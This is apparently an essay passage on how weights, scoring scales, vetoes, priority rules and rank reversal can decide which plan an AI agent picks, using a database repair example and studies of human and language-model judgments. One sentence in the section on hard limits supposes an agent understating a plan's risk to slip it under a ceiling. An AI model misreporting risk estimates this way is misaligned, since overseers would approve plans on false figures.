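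Most other studies report similar results. von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that weights adjusted too little to range with both methods they tried, and adjusted less with direct ratios than with regression estimates. In Monat's table of eight studies, theirs has an average index of 0.34, as does a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler. Four others found little or no sensitivity in most or all of their tests, and only one, by Goldstein, is listed as "relatively high". Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found that weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which several language-model systems use, were significantly less sensitive to range than swing or trade-off weights.

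Researchers disagree about the remedy. According to Monat, Weber and Borcherding (1993), in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, concluded that analysts should stop using importance-based methods. Monat thinks this is unfounded and would keep importance ratings, but with fixed scales, because people find the ratings natural. Monat's claim that people "cannot" adjust properly seems too strong given Fischer's 0.78. A fixed scale stops the trade-off between criteria from shifting as the list of plans changes, but the trade-off may still be wrong, because a respondent who rates "importance" may have in mind endpoints quite different from the scale's.

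Asking people for prices doesn't fully solve the problem either. Baron cites a study in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 than for one that prevented four. If they would pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger, the price of preventing one injury per 100,000 is $25 or $10, depending on which device the analyst asked about.

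### Splitting a criterion

Weights also depend on how finely the criteria are divided. In 1988 Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt reported that dividing a criterion in two raises its total weight, which is called the splitting effect. Suppose the agent replaces "time" with "hours of staff work" and "hours that customers wait", both of which equal the length of the repair. Each part should then get 3 of the 6 points for time. If the respondent instead gives each part 5 points because both sound fairly important, the weights for data loss, time in total and cost become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17. Plan A now scores 58, plan B 52 and plan C 50.

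Plan A now beats plan C, although the plans and the business are the same. The price of an hour rose from $37.50 to $62.50, and plan A wins above $50. An agent that drafts its own list of criteria can cause this change by accident, and a reviewer who looks only at the four weights will find them reasonable.

Monat reports that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared several methods of setting weights in 2001 and found that none was clearly best.

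### When exact weights matter

However, the weights often make little difference to the choice. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that equal weights can predict about as well as carefully chosen ones. Edwards and Barron proposed in 1994 that analysts ask only for a ranking of the criteria and convert the ranks to weights by formula. For three criteria, the formula gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and plan C still wins. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's own results, nearly all of the students' revised weights were wrong, but the best option differed from the one under the correct weights in only three of 40 cases.

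Recent work on language models has similar results. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) ranks 14 models by the quality of their plans on seven measures. Switching from weights learned from human preferences to equal weights barely changes the order, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.89 under two kinds of prompt. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which ranks 37 models as imitators of survey respondents, reports a correlation of 0.99 between the results under equal weights and those under its default weights. But the weights do affect whether the best model beats one of the statistical baselines or only ties with it.

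Equal weights work best when the criteria agree, as they do when a strong model is strong at nearly everything. But the criteria must conflict on an agent's shortlist once dominated plans are removed, because each remaining plan is better than any other on something and worse on something else. In the database example, plan A is best on time and cost but worst on data loss. With equal weights, it scores 67, compared with 50 for plan C and 42 for plan B, so the agent runs the riskiest repair.

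A change in which plan scores highest doesn't always matter much, since plans with nearly equal totals may be nearly equally good. Whether they are depends on the weights getting the trade-offs between criteria roughly right.

### Weights from language models

People who ask language models for weights usually ask how important each criterion is. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), for example, ChatGPT simulates a panel of experts that determines the "relative importance" of ten criteria. People gave the least range-sensitive answers when asked this kind of question.

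The obvious test on language models is to ask for weights, double one range and ask again, but nobody seems to have published it. Nobody seems to have tested the splitting effect on their weights either. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) comes close by dividing one grading criterion into several, but it divides the points equally among the parts, so the total weight can't change. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) varies the context of a purchase rather than the range of prices or quality, and no model in it matches people's changes in sensitivity to price and quality across all the kinds of context. Models learn from what people write, so they may well have picked up the human habit of treating importance as fixed, but that is a guess. An overseer could test it in minutes with the database example, where the weight for data loss should rise from 0.5 to 0.67 when its range doubles.

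Weights that models assign directly don't seem to add much, even where ranges don't matter. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, had GPT-4.1 weight yes-or-no criteria for judging which of two answers people would prefer. Compared with equal weights, its weights changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of six benchmarks, and lowered it on two. Having the model compare two criteria at a time, in both orders, raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate its results. They also show that when criteria overlap, equal weights count the same merit more than once, much as in the split of "time" above.

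In the fullest study of the problem, *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (October 2026), Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues obtained weights from models in two ways and then checked how the weights affected decisions.

Boresta and colleagues had three agents rate the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime at an outpatient clinic from 1 to 9. All three agents ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with instructions to represent patient intake, the doctor or the scheduler. The researchers collected 2,400 responses and varied the state of the clinic. When the average wait was 25 to 40 minutes longer, the agents rated waiting time 0.5 to 0.7 points higher. When the clinic was running late and facing more overtime, they rated overtime 1.7 to 3.0 points higher. Before any discussion, each agent gave relatively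 more weight to its own role's concern than the others did.

Discussion made the ratings worse by these measures. After three rounds of exchanging scores, the average response to longer waits fell from 0.59 points to 0.29, or to 0.19 if the agents also exchanged arguments. Of 12 measured differences between roles, only three remained after the agents exchanged scores and only one remained if they also exchanged arguments, and several reversed. A simple rule that moved every agent's scores towards the average kept all 12 differences, because it never changes the order of the scores.

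It's not clear what the agents' initial ratings mean. An extra minute of overtime may be worse when staff are already late, and so deserve more weight. Or the agents may have given high ratings to whatever looked alarming in the prompt. The ratings imply a trade-off between minutes of overtime and minutes of waiting only once the criteria are scaled. To make the numbers comparable, Boresta and colleagues divided waiting time by 120 minutes and the other two criteria by 60. By my arithmetic, the average weights after the arguments then make a minute of overtime count as much as 1.3 minutes of waiting in the clinic with long waits and 2.1 in the one with more overtime. Dividing waiting by 60 instead would have halved both figures. Boresta and colleagues acknowledge that the schedules depend on these scales as well as on the ratings.

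For an emergency department, Boresta and colleagues instead inferred weights from choices. Agents playing a patient, a physician or an operations manager chose between pairs of 11 arrangements, each with an average waiting time and weekly opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Every pair appeared in both orders. The researchers fitted a model of the choices to 24 pairs and tested it on the other 31.

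With Qwen3.5-9B, the fitted model's predictions were right 86% to 90% of the time, but a rule that always predicted the first option was right as often. When the order of the options was swapped, the agents picked the same arrangement for only 19% to 26% of the test pairs. In 30 extra choices where one option was better on both counts, they took the worse one six times, always when the better one came second. A weight fitted to such choices is therefore mostly an artefact of option order. The larger Qwen3.5-27B never took the worse option, but its choices still depended heavily on order. The waiting times and opening hours clearly improved the predictions for only two of its three roles, and for none of the smaller model's.

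Boresta and colleagues then compared choosing an option using the average weights with choosing the one whose worst result across a set of plausible weights was least bad. The two methods led to different schedules in ten of 16 clinic comparisons and different arrangements in five of six emergency department comparisons. These counts partly reflect how wide the researchers made the sets, which in the clinic include combinations of weights that no agent reported.

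For the 27B operations manager, two close estimates of the weight for waiting time, 0.645 and 0.662, led to different arrangements. The first makes a minute of average waiting worth 7.6 opening hours a week and the second makes it worth 8.2, and the choice changes at 8.1. A hospital manager could have a view on whether a minute is worth more or less than that. The study has no human stakeholders to compare with, and its models are far weaker than the leading ones.

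Stronger models have related problems. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked each model for the most a described user would pay for each of two items, then for the price change that would make the user indifferent between the two offers. After adjusting for the listed prices, the answers should agree. In 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, they differed by more than chance would explain, and in 2% to 13% they clearly implied preferences for opposite offers. Ford and colleagues note that people are inconsistent too, but that nobody has yet run the same test on people.

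### Who should set the weights?

The case for letting the agent set the weights is mainly practical. Surveying everyone with a stake in a decision is slow, while an agent can produce weights for every new list of plans. The agent also has the range of the plans' scores on each criterion, which an overseer writing instructions months earlier could not have had. And the overseers' own importance ratings would probably not change with those ranges.

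When a model supplies the weights, the choice of model decides the priorities. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimates how much weight model judges give to various qualities of an answer. Each judge's priorities are stable, with reliabilities above 0.9, but the average correlation between judges is only 0.61. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), several models would accept €1 to €5 on a user's behalf for a moderately painful stimulus, GPT-4o wanted almost €150, and Mixtral refused altogether. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found that Llama 3.3 70B valued free cancellation of a hotel room far more highly than other models did. *PriceBench* (2026), which infers such valuations from the bookings of 28 models, points out that an agent uses these defaults when it does the buying. An organisation that upgrades its agent could therefore change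 how much it pays to save an hour or avoid a point of risk without anyone deciding to.

I think it would be better for overseers to set prices, for code to turn them into weights, and for the agent to supply only the estimates. The code would multiply each price by the range across the current plans. At $37.50 an hour, a range of eight hours comes to $300. At $125 a percentage point, a four-point range in data-loss risk comes to $500. The cost range is $200. Dividing each amount by the $1,000 total gives weights of 0.3 for time, 0.5 for data loss and 0.2 for cost. If plan A's risk were 9%, the same calculation would give data loss its correct weight of 0.67 without anyone having to adjust it.

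Overseers can still give bad trade-off rates between criteria, but code can catch some inconsistencies. If an overseer values a point of risk at both 3.3 hours and $125, and an hour at $100, at least one of those answers has to change, because 3.3 hours would be worth $330. Baron reports that people who faced such conflicts in their judgments about health resolved them without serious objections.

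Some criteria have no natural price. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a method in which a model estimates what a user would pay for each feature, uses ratings from −100 to 100 when money makes no sense, but then it is again hard to know what a point means. Prices can also change with circumstances. An hour of repair costs a shop more on the last weekend before Christmas, and the agent may notice the date before its overseers do. It could then propose a higher price and give its reason. The record would show the overseers' standing price beside the proposed one, so that whoever approves the plan can see which price decided the winner.

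## Can the choice of scale or formula decide which plan wins?

Plan C won the database example with 60 points, against 52.5 for plan B and 50 for plan A. That result depends on a choice that few readers of the record would think to question. The agent scored the chance of data loss on a local scale, from 5% to 1%. It could just as reasonably have used a fixed scale, on which a 10% chance scores 0 and no chance at all scores 100. With the same weights, the record would then look like this:

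| Plan | Time (weight 0.3) | Chance of data loss (weight 0.5) | Cost (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 2 hours: 100 | 5%: 50 | $100: 100 | 75 |
| B | 6 hours: 50 | 2%: 80 | $300: 0 | 55 |
| C | 10 hours: 0 | 1%: 90 | $200: 50 | 55 |

Plan A, the riskiest of the three, now wins by 20 points, even though the facts about the plans and the weights have not changed.

The weight of 0.5 is now spread over ten percentage points of risk instead of four, so each point is worth $50 instead of $125. The four points of risk that plan C avoids are now worth only $200 instead of $500, which doesn't make up for its extra time and cost. Moving both ends of the scale by the same amount changes every plan's score equally, so only the scale's length affects which plan wins. With these weights, plans A and C tie on a scale five points long, and plan A wins on any longer one. On a scale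 from 0% to 100%, which an agent might well consider natural for a probability, plan A scores 97.5 and plan C 59.5.

To keep a point of risk at $125, the weight has to grow with the scale. Ten points are worth $1,250, and recalculating the weights from the prices gives 0.714 for data loss, 0.171 for time and 0.114 for cost. Plan C wins again, with 70.0 against 65.7 for plan B and 64.3 for plan A, and its lead over each is worth the same in dollars as on the local scale. Overseers who set prices and let code calculate the weights can therefore use either scale.

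In every method that averages weighted scores, including the analytic hierarchy process, the ranking depends on the scoring scales if the weights stay the same. Steele, Carmel and colleagues (2009) drew attention to this problem in *Uses and Misuses of Multicriteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) in Environmental Decision Making*.

According to a blog summary of *Uses and Misuses of Multi-Criteria Decision Matrix (MCDA) in Environmental Decision-Making* (2012), analysts usually test how sensitive a result is to the weights but overlook the scales. In the database example, that test would be falsely reassuring. An auditor could vary the weight on data loss from 0.45 to 0.55 on the local scale, adjusting the other two in proportion, and plan C would win every time.

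### The case for fixed scales

Local scales can also fail badly. In Monat's example, a buyer chooses between an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900, and gives price a weight of 0.7. On a local scale, a $200 difference moves the price score from 0 to 10, so the Cavalier wins, although it has the worst fuel economy and styling and is no better on performance. On a fixed scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the three prices score 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and the Accord wins. Monat calculates that the Cavalier would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer kept the local scale and adjusted the weights about as well as people typically do with swing weighting.

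Monat then tried both approaches on 42 graduate students and staff, using three similar cars. With fixed scales and importance ratings, everyone's scores ranked the Accord first, the Saturn second and the Cavalier third. With local scales and swing weights, the Accord still came first for 41 of the 42, but the Cavalier ranked ahead of the Saturn for six. A similar test with televisions favoured fixed scales more strongly, and one with guitars found little difference.

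These tests don't settle much. Monat designed them around nearly equal prices, the case in which local scales do worst, and decided in advance what the right answers were. The Cavalier was $100 cheaper than the Saturn, and a buyer could reasonably prefer the $100 to one more mile per gallon and slightly better styling.

Somebody also has to choose the ends of a fixed scale, and people choose very different ones. Monat's participants gave terrible prices for a family saloon that ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and excellent prices from $10,000 to $22,000. Two people with the same importance ratings could therefore value a dollar very differently. The ends also change over time. One of Monat's colleagues considered 15 cents an excellent price for a gallon of petrol in 1973 and 40 cents a terrible one, and by 2009 the figures were $1.25 and $4.00. Monat counts this flexibility as an advantage,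 but it is a nuisance for an analyst comparing several hundred repairs, because a score of 80 for data loss means a 2% chance in every record only if the ends stay the same.

Plans can also fall outside the scale. A plan with a 15% chance of losing data scores −50 on the scale from 0% to 10%. If the software cuts scores off at zero, a plan with a 15% chance and a plan with a 90% chance both score zero.

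### Ratings from 1 to 5

Hours and percentages have units, but a criterion such as how easy a plan would be to undo has none, so the agent has to give a rating, often from 1 to 5. Adding up such ratings assumes that the gap between 1 and 2 is worth as much as the gap between 4 and 5. Leaderboards of language models routinely treat ratings as evenly spaced. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can reverse the effects researchers are trying to estimate, and that collecting more data doesn't help.

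The database plans fit neatly on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Plan | Time (weight 0.3) | Data loss (weight 0.5) | Cost (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.1 |
| C (chosen) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.4 |

Plan C wins, as it did with the original scores. But suppose the overseers consider a 1 unacceptable, a 3 decent and a 4 nearly as good as a 5. They might then give 0 points to a 1, 70 to a 3, 90 to a 4 and 100 to a 5. The totals become 50 for plan A, 66 for plan B and 64 for plan C, so plan B wins with the same ratings and weights.

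Abbas and Hupman (2023), in *Scale dependence in weight and rate multicriteria decision methods*, simulated random decisions and tested how the rankings responded to changes of this kind, which alter the values behind the ratings but never their order. The rankings were sensitive to the scale except in a few special cases, and became more so as the number of options or criteria grew. In a small version of this test on the database, the values of the ratings 2, 3 and 4 are random numbers between 0 and 100, sorted into the right order. Plan B wins about 31% of the time and plan C wins the rest.

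Plan A never wins. It has a rating of 5 on criteria with half the total weight and a 1 on the other half. Plan C also has a 5 on half the weight, but it has a 3 or better on 70% of it. Plan C therefore has at least as much weight as plan A at or above every rating level, so no change in the value of the steps can put plan A ahead. A ranking of any two plans is safe when this condition holds. Abbas and Hupman borrowed this result from the theory of stochastic dominance, which deals with when one gamble is better than another for anyone who prefers more to less. The theory applies here because weights that sum to 1 behave like probabilities.

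Plans B and C have no such relationship, because plan C has more weight at 5 but plan B has more at 3 or better. Abbas and Hupman found that rankings are especially sensitive when one option's ratings lie inside the range of another's, as plan B's ratings of 1 to 4 lie inside plan C's range of 1 to 5. It is therefore particularly hard to use ratings to choose between an all-rounder and a plan with great strengths and weaknesses.

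The guarantee against plan A is limited too, because it assumes that a 4 is worth the same on every criterion before weighting. If the agent rated data loss more leniently than time, giving a 5% chance of loss a 3 instead of a 1, plan A would win with 4.0. Abbas and Hupman advise practitioners and officials to be cautious about results that depend on such scales.

### When a language model gives the ratings

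A language model's scores may also depend on which numbers the scale offers. Most of the evidence comes from models judging other models' answers, rather than from agents rating plans.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They allowed fractions throughout, so only the range differed. After conversion to a common scale, each model's three sets of scores nearly matched on moral choices and toxic language, with an average agreement of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. On open-ended chat answers, the average fell to 0.74, and agreement for the smallest model, Mistral 7B, was only 0.48.

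Li and colleagues also compared the models' scores with those of 12 graduate students. Agreement was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10. The gaps are modest, and the scale from 0 to 10 did best on the chat answers, so these results aren't a strong reason to prefer one scale everywhere.

Less familiar ranges shift scores more. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested 13 ranges, mainly with GPT-5-mini. Compared with a scale from 0 to 5, 14.2% of the scores on the other 12 moved by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. In a further test with a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a scale from 0 to 100. The model gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because it tends to choose round numbers, and on that scale a 7.0 converts to only 80 out of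 100. Telling the model to give the maximum for a fully correct answer cut the share of shifted scores from 64.8% to 3.2% in mathematics, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended requests.

Nobody would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 for a record, but software might generate one from the ends of a local scale. Stronger judges' scores generally changed less when the scale changed. When it changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Scores from the leading models of late 2026 probably change even less. A shift that affects every plan equally does no harm, but one that moves only some plans' scores could change which plan wins. Ratings moved more on tasks that call for judgment than on tasks with a checkable answer.

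A finer scale gives less extra detail than it seems to. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 15,406 answers in several formats. On the scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, mostly multiples of five. The researchers calculate that this gave about as much resolution as 7 to 12 equally used levels. The models compared about four answers per prompt, close to the number of plans an agent might list. The top score was tied in 77% to 78% of prompts with yes-or-no verdicts, 60% to 66% with ratings from 1 to 5, and 40% to 47% with scores from 0 to 100. A lead of one or two points on a criterion that a model has scored out of 100 therefore deserves little trust.

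Models also differ in how much of a scale they use. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models spread their scores from 1 to 10, while two Qwen models mostly gave scores near 10. Scoring within such a narrow range can cancel the effect of a criterion's weight. If an agent rated the safety of plans A, B and C at 80, 90 and 90 out of 100, safety would contribute at most five points to the difference between any two plans, despite its weight of 0.5. The totals would be 90, 60 and 55, and plan A would win.

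When there is something to measure, it is better not to ask for a rating. Code can convert a 2% chance to the same score every time, whether that score is 75 or 80, so the only judgment left in that entry is the 2% estimate.

### Letting speed pay for danger

Even with the right scales and weights, a plan with almost any level of risk will win under an additive score if it is fast or cheap enough. Suppose the repair happens when each hour costs the business $200. At $125 per point of risk, plan A would win even with a 9% chance of losing the data.

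Someone who stands by the $125 should accept that result, because putting a price on risk allows more risk in exchange for saved time. But there are good reasons not to rely on the price so heavily. People may be able to say what a point of risk is worth when the chance of loss is around 2%, but not when it is 9%. The price per point could also rise steeply as the risk grows, for example if the business could explain one lost database to its customers but not several a year.

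A veto prevents the trade-off. A 3% limit on the chance of data loss eliminates plan A whatever the weights are. The limit applies to the percentage itself, so the agent's choice of scale doesn't affect it either. Plans B and C remain, and plan C still wins on the original scores.

Vetoes have a long history in decision analysis. In the mid-1960s, Bernard Roy and colleagues at the French consultancy SEMA ran into problems with weighted sums while advising firms on new activities. They developed ELECTRE, a family of methods for comparing options in pairs. One option outranks another if the criteria in its favour carry enough weight and it is not so much worse on any other criterion as to trigger a veto.

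In the database example, plan A does better than plan C on time and cost, which have a combined weight of 0.5. Plan C does better on data loss, which also has a weight of 0.5. If half the weight is enough for one plan to outrank another, each outranks the other. With a veto threshold of three percentage points on the risk of data loss, plan C still outranks plan A, but plan A no longer outranks plan C because its risk is four points higher.

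In a simple ELECTRE comparison, each criterion's weight works like votes for the plan that does better on it. Lengthening the scale for data loss changes nothing, because only the direction of the difference counts until it is large enough to trigger the veto. *Valuation for Sustainable Development* distinguishes weights that act as conversion factors, as in an additive score, from weights that express the relative importance of criteria, as in methods that don't allow trade-offs. The usual question about how important each criterion is therefore makes more sense for ELECTRE than for a weighted sum. The drawback is that a saving of one dollar counts as much as a saving of $1,000, although later versions of the method let users set thresholds below which a difference doesn't count.

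An ELECTRE veto also limits the gap in risk between two plans, not the level of risk. If an agent lists three plans with risks of 20%, 21% and 22%, none of them triggers a veto set at three percentage points. An overseer who finds a 20% risk intolerable needs an absolute ceiling on risk.

### Priority orders

Engineers of self-driving cars face a more urgent version of the same problem, since few people would let a smoother ride make up for hitting a pedestrian. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed ranking the rules instead of weighting them. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. For example, a car may cross a double line to avoid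 a collision because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about lines, and no number of avoided line crossings could outweigh a collision.

If the database overseers rank data loss first, time second and cost third, plan C wins because it has the lowest risk. It would still win if it took 1,000 hours, or if plan B's risk were 1.01% instead of 2%. The main objection to strict priority is that exact ties are rare when the top criterion is a continuous quantity, so the criteria below it rarely matter.

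The overseers can fix this by counting only the part of the risk above 3% as a violation. Plan A then has a violation of two points, plans B and C tie at zero, and plan B wins on time. Every plan in the example has now won under a method that a sensible person might choose. But this fix treats a plan with a 2.9% risk as just as safe as one with a 0.1% risk.

Censi and colleagues also let designers leave the order incomplete. If the overseers rank data loss above the other two criteria but don't rank time against cost, plans B and C are incomparable, since plan B is faster and plan C is cheaper. Censi and colleagues see this as useful freedom for the people who build the system. But when an agent has to choose between such plans, something outside the written rules decides, and the record ought to show what it was. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes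 the order complete by sorting rules into classes and ranking all the classes, so that any two rules either have equal priority or one comes first.

Finding one priority order that suits every situation is no easier than finding one set of weights. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark built on rulebooks, presents its orderings only as baselines because priorities differ between driving situations. It includes an algorithm that swaps priorities between groups of rules until the results match people's preferences as well as possible. Changing the order this way may improve the rulebook, but it weakens one advantage of rulebooks, that people can decide the order in public before anyone drives.

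### Multiplied gates

A third approach keeps the weighted sum for ordinary criteria and multiplies it by the scores on critical ones. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for the planning software of self-driving cars, scores each planned path over four seconds as

score = collision × road × (5 × margin + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

The collision score is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it hits a vehicle or a person. The road score is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. Inside the brackets, the margin score depends on whether the car stays enough seconds away from a collision. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that failing one of the multiplied rules makes the whole score zero, while the added terms can compensate for each other. A car that hits a static object scores at most 0.5, but one that stands still safely and comfortably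 scores 7/12, or 0.58.

The weights of 5, 5 and 2 seem to matter little. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in a 2024 competition with 143 teams stayed in the same order when the weights were made equal, perhaps because the multiplied rules had already dealt with the worst failures. But the weighted part can still depend on scale. *PlanWAM* (2026), which calls the multiplied scores safety gates, describes a version that measures progress relative to the other proposed paths, in effect using a local scale.

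Multiplying the scores together would be a mistake. The Conversation's *How to make better decisions using scoring systems* describes a variant that multiplies the weighted scores, and says it favours good all-round performance. On the local scale from 0 to 100, all three database plans score zero overall, because each is worst on something. With ratings from 1 to 5, plan A gets 5 × 1 × 5 = 25, plan B 12 and plan C 15, so plan A wins despite its rating of 1 for data loss. Multiplying each rating by its weight doesn't change the ranking, because it changes all three products by the same factor. The weights have an effect only if they are used as exponents, and plan C then beats plan B by about 2.79 to 2.78.

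### The trouble with limits

Under any hard limit, a tiny difference in an estimate can decide whether a plan is allowed. With a 3% ceiling, a plan with a 3.1% chance of data loss is rejected even if it takes an hour and costs nothing, while a plan with a 2.9% chance can go ahead. In a weighted sum at $125 per percentage point, that difference in risk is worth $25. An agent's estimates are rarely accurate enough to justify treating the two plans so differently, and an agent that favours the first plan needs to understate its risk only slightly to get it through.

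Grading the violation makes the cutoff less abrupt. Censi and colleagues would measure how long a car exceeds the speed limit, not just whether it does, and *NAVSIM* uses its score of 0.5 for static objects. But a graded multiplier again lets strength elsewhere make up for part of the failure, so a large enough advantage can still outweigh the violation, which a veto would prevent.

A limit can also be unsuitable in some situations. The second version of NAVSIM has four multiplied rules, including new ones for traffic lights and driving direction. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that the benchmark drops a penalty where the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, which reduces the number of sensible manoeuvres that score zero. A database might need a similar exception. If leaving a failing disk alone carries a 20% chance of losing the data, a 3% ceiling would block a repair that lowers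 the chance to 5%.

The methods also behave differently when every plan breaks the limit. A ceiling rejects them all, and multiplied gates can score them all at zero. A rulebook still picks the least bad one. Censi and colleagues deliberately left out the concept of an infeasible outcome, because a car about to crash has to do something. An agent repairing a database can usually stop and ask a person, so a hard ceiling is more practical there than on the road. With the failing disk, though, the 20% risk continues while the agent waits for an answer.

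## Can adding a plan that nobody would choose change the winner?

It can if the agent scores its plans on local scales. Suppose the agent adds a plan D to the database example, which takes 6 hours, has a 10% chance of losing data and costs $300. Plan B takes the same time and costs the same, but has only a 2% risk. Plan B therefore dominates plan D, and nobody would choose plan D. With the same weights as before, the record now looks like this:

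| Plan | Time (weight 0.3) | Chance of data loss (weight 0.5) | Cost (weight 0.2) | Total | Total without plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 100 | 55.6 | 100 | 77.8 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 88.9 | 0 | 59.4 | 52.5 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 0 | 0 | 15 | – |

Adding plan D moves plan A from last of three to first, with a lead of almost 18 points. Decision analysts call this a rank reversal, a change in the order of two plans caused by adding or removing a third.

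Plan D widens the data-loss scale from four percentage points to nine. The weight of 0.5 is now spread over a longer range, so each point of risk counts for about $56 instead of $125. Plan C's risk is four points lower than plan A's, an advantage now worth $222 instead of $500. Plan C's extra time and cost come to $400, so plan A now scores higher. Any added plan with a risk above 6% has the same effect, provided its time and cost stay within the existing ranges.

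On a fixed scale from 0% to 10%, plan D would score zero for data loss and the other plans' scores would stay the same. Pricing the criteria in dollars also solves the problem, because adding plan D doesn't change the other plans' totals. At $125 a point and $37.50 an hour, the totals are $700 for plan C, $775 for plan B, $800 for plan A and $1,775 for plan D.

Plan C's original win had a similar weakness. If plan B is removed from the original list, the top of the cost scale drops from $300 to $200, and plans A and C tie at 50. Plan C beat plan A only because the losing plan B, at $300, raised plan C's cost score.

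### The dispute over the analytic hierarchy process

Valerie Belton and Tony Gear drew attention to rank reversal in 1983 with an example against the analytic hierarchy process. In the original version of the process, the options' scores on each criterion add up to 1, so a new option takes part of its share from every other option. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, reproduce the example, which has three equally weighted criteria:

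| Option | Values on the three criteria | Original score | Score after adding a copy of Y | Score with Belton and Gear's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 9, 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Y | 9, 1, 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Z | 1, 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Copy of Y | 9, 1, 9 | – | 0.29 | 0.70 |

Y beats X until the copy of Y is added, and then X wins. On the first criterion, where Y is strong, the copy cuts Y's share from 9/11 to 9/20. On the second, where X is strong, it cuts X's share only from 9/11 to 9/12.

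Belton and Gear proposed dividing each value by the best value on that criterion instead of by the total. Y then beats X with or without the copy. A dominated option can't raise the best value on any criterion, so adding one can't change the winner under this method. A new option that does raise the best value on some criterion can still change how the existing options rank. Triantaphyllou and colleagues note that a 1989 paper found similar contradictions with both methods when the new option was not an exact copy.

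Thomas Saaty, who invented the process, objected that identical options don't belong in the same decision. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, answered with an example about summer sports. Someone rates tennis above golf, then discovers hiking and gives it the same ratings as tennis. The process may now recommend golf, although the person prefers both tennis and hiking. Hiking is not a copy of tennis, and it would be odd to exclude it. Schoner also showed that a reversal doesn't require equal ratings. In another example, two options tie at 0.5. After a third option is added, the one that dominates it scores 0.35 and the other scores 0.38.

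*Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Dyer, 1990) called the process's rankings arbitrary. Dyer blamed an assumption made in nearly all published applications, that people can weight the criteria without considering the options. Asking how important data loss is without giving its range is the same mistake. To fix it, Dyer proposed combining the process with multi-attribute utility theory. Schoner's repairs also tie the weights to particular options. For example, a house buyer would say how many times as much the listed houses' locations are worth, in total, as their sizes. When the list changes, the weights change too, so the relative values of the houses stay the same.

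Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, accept much of this in practice. They describe an "ideal mode" that divides each value by the best one, and report that all the software they know of includes it. To preserve the order, the user compares each later option with the original best and lets it score above 1 if it is better, which amounts to using a fixed scale. They keep the original version for decisions where uniqueness matters.

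Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim that a later version of Belton and Gear's repair can rank the same two options in either order, depending on which the analyst enters first. But their calculation starts with equal weights in both cases. Because the weights refer to the first option, equal weights imply different trade-offs when that option changes. The result seems to support Dyer's complaint about weights more than it shows that a fixed reference point would fail.

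### When a reversal is reasonable

Saaty never accepted that adding an option should never change the ranking of the others, and he had some good examples. One comes from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant prefers salmon but orders steak, because a bad cook is less likely to ruin steak. When the waiter says the restaurant also serves frogs' legs, the diner concludes that the chef must be good and switches to salmon.

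Schoner agrees that the diner is right to switch, because the frogs' legs gave the diner information about the salmon. His test is to remove the new option and see whether the choice changes back. If the waiter says that the frogs' legs have run out, the diner still wants salmon. Plan D fails this test because plan C wins again once plan D is removed.

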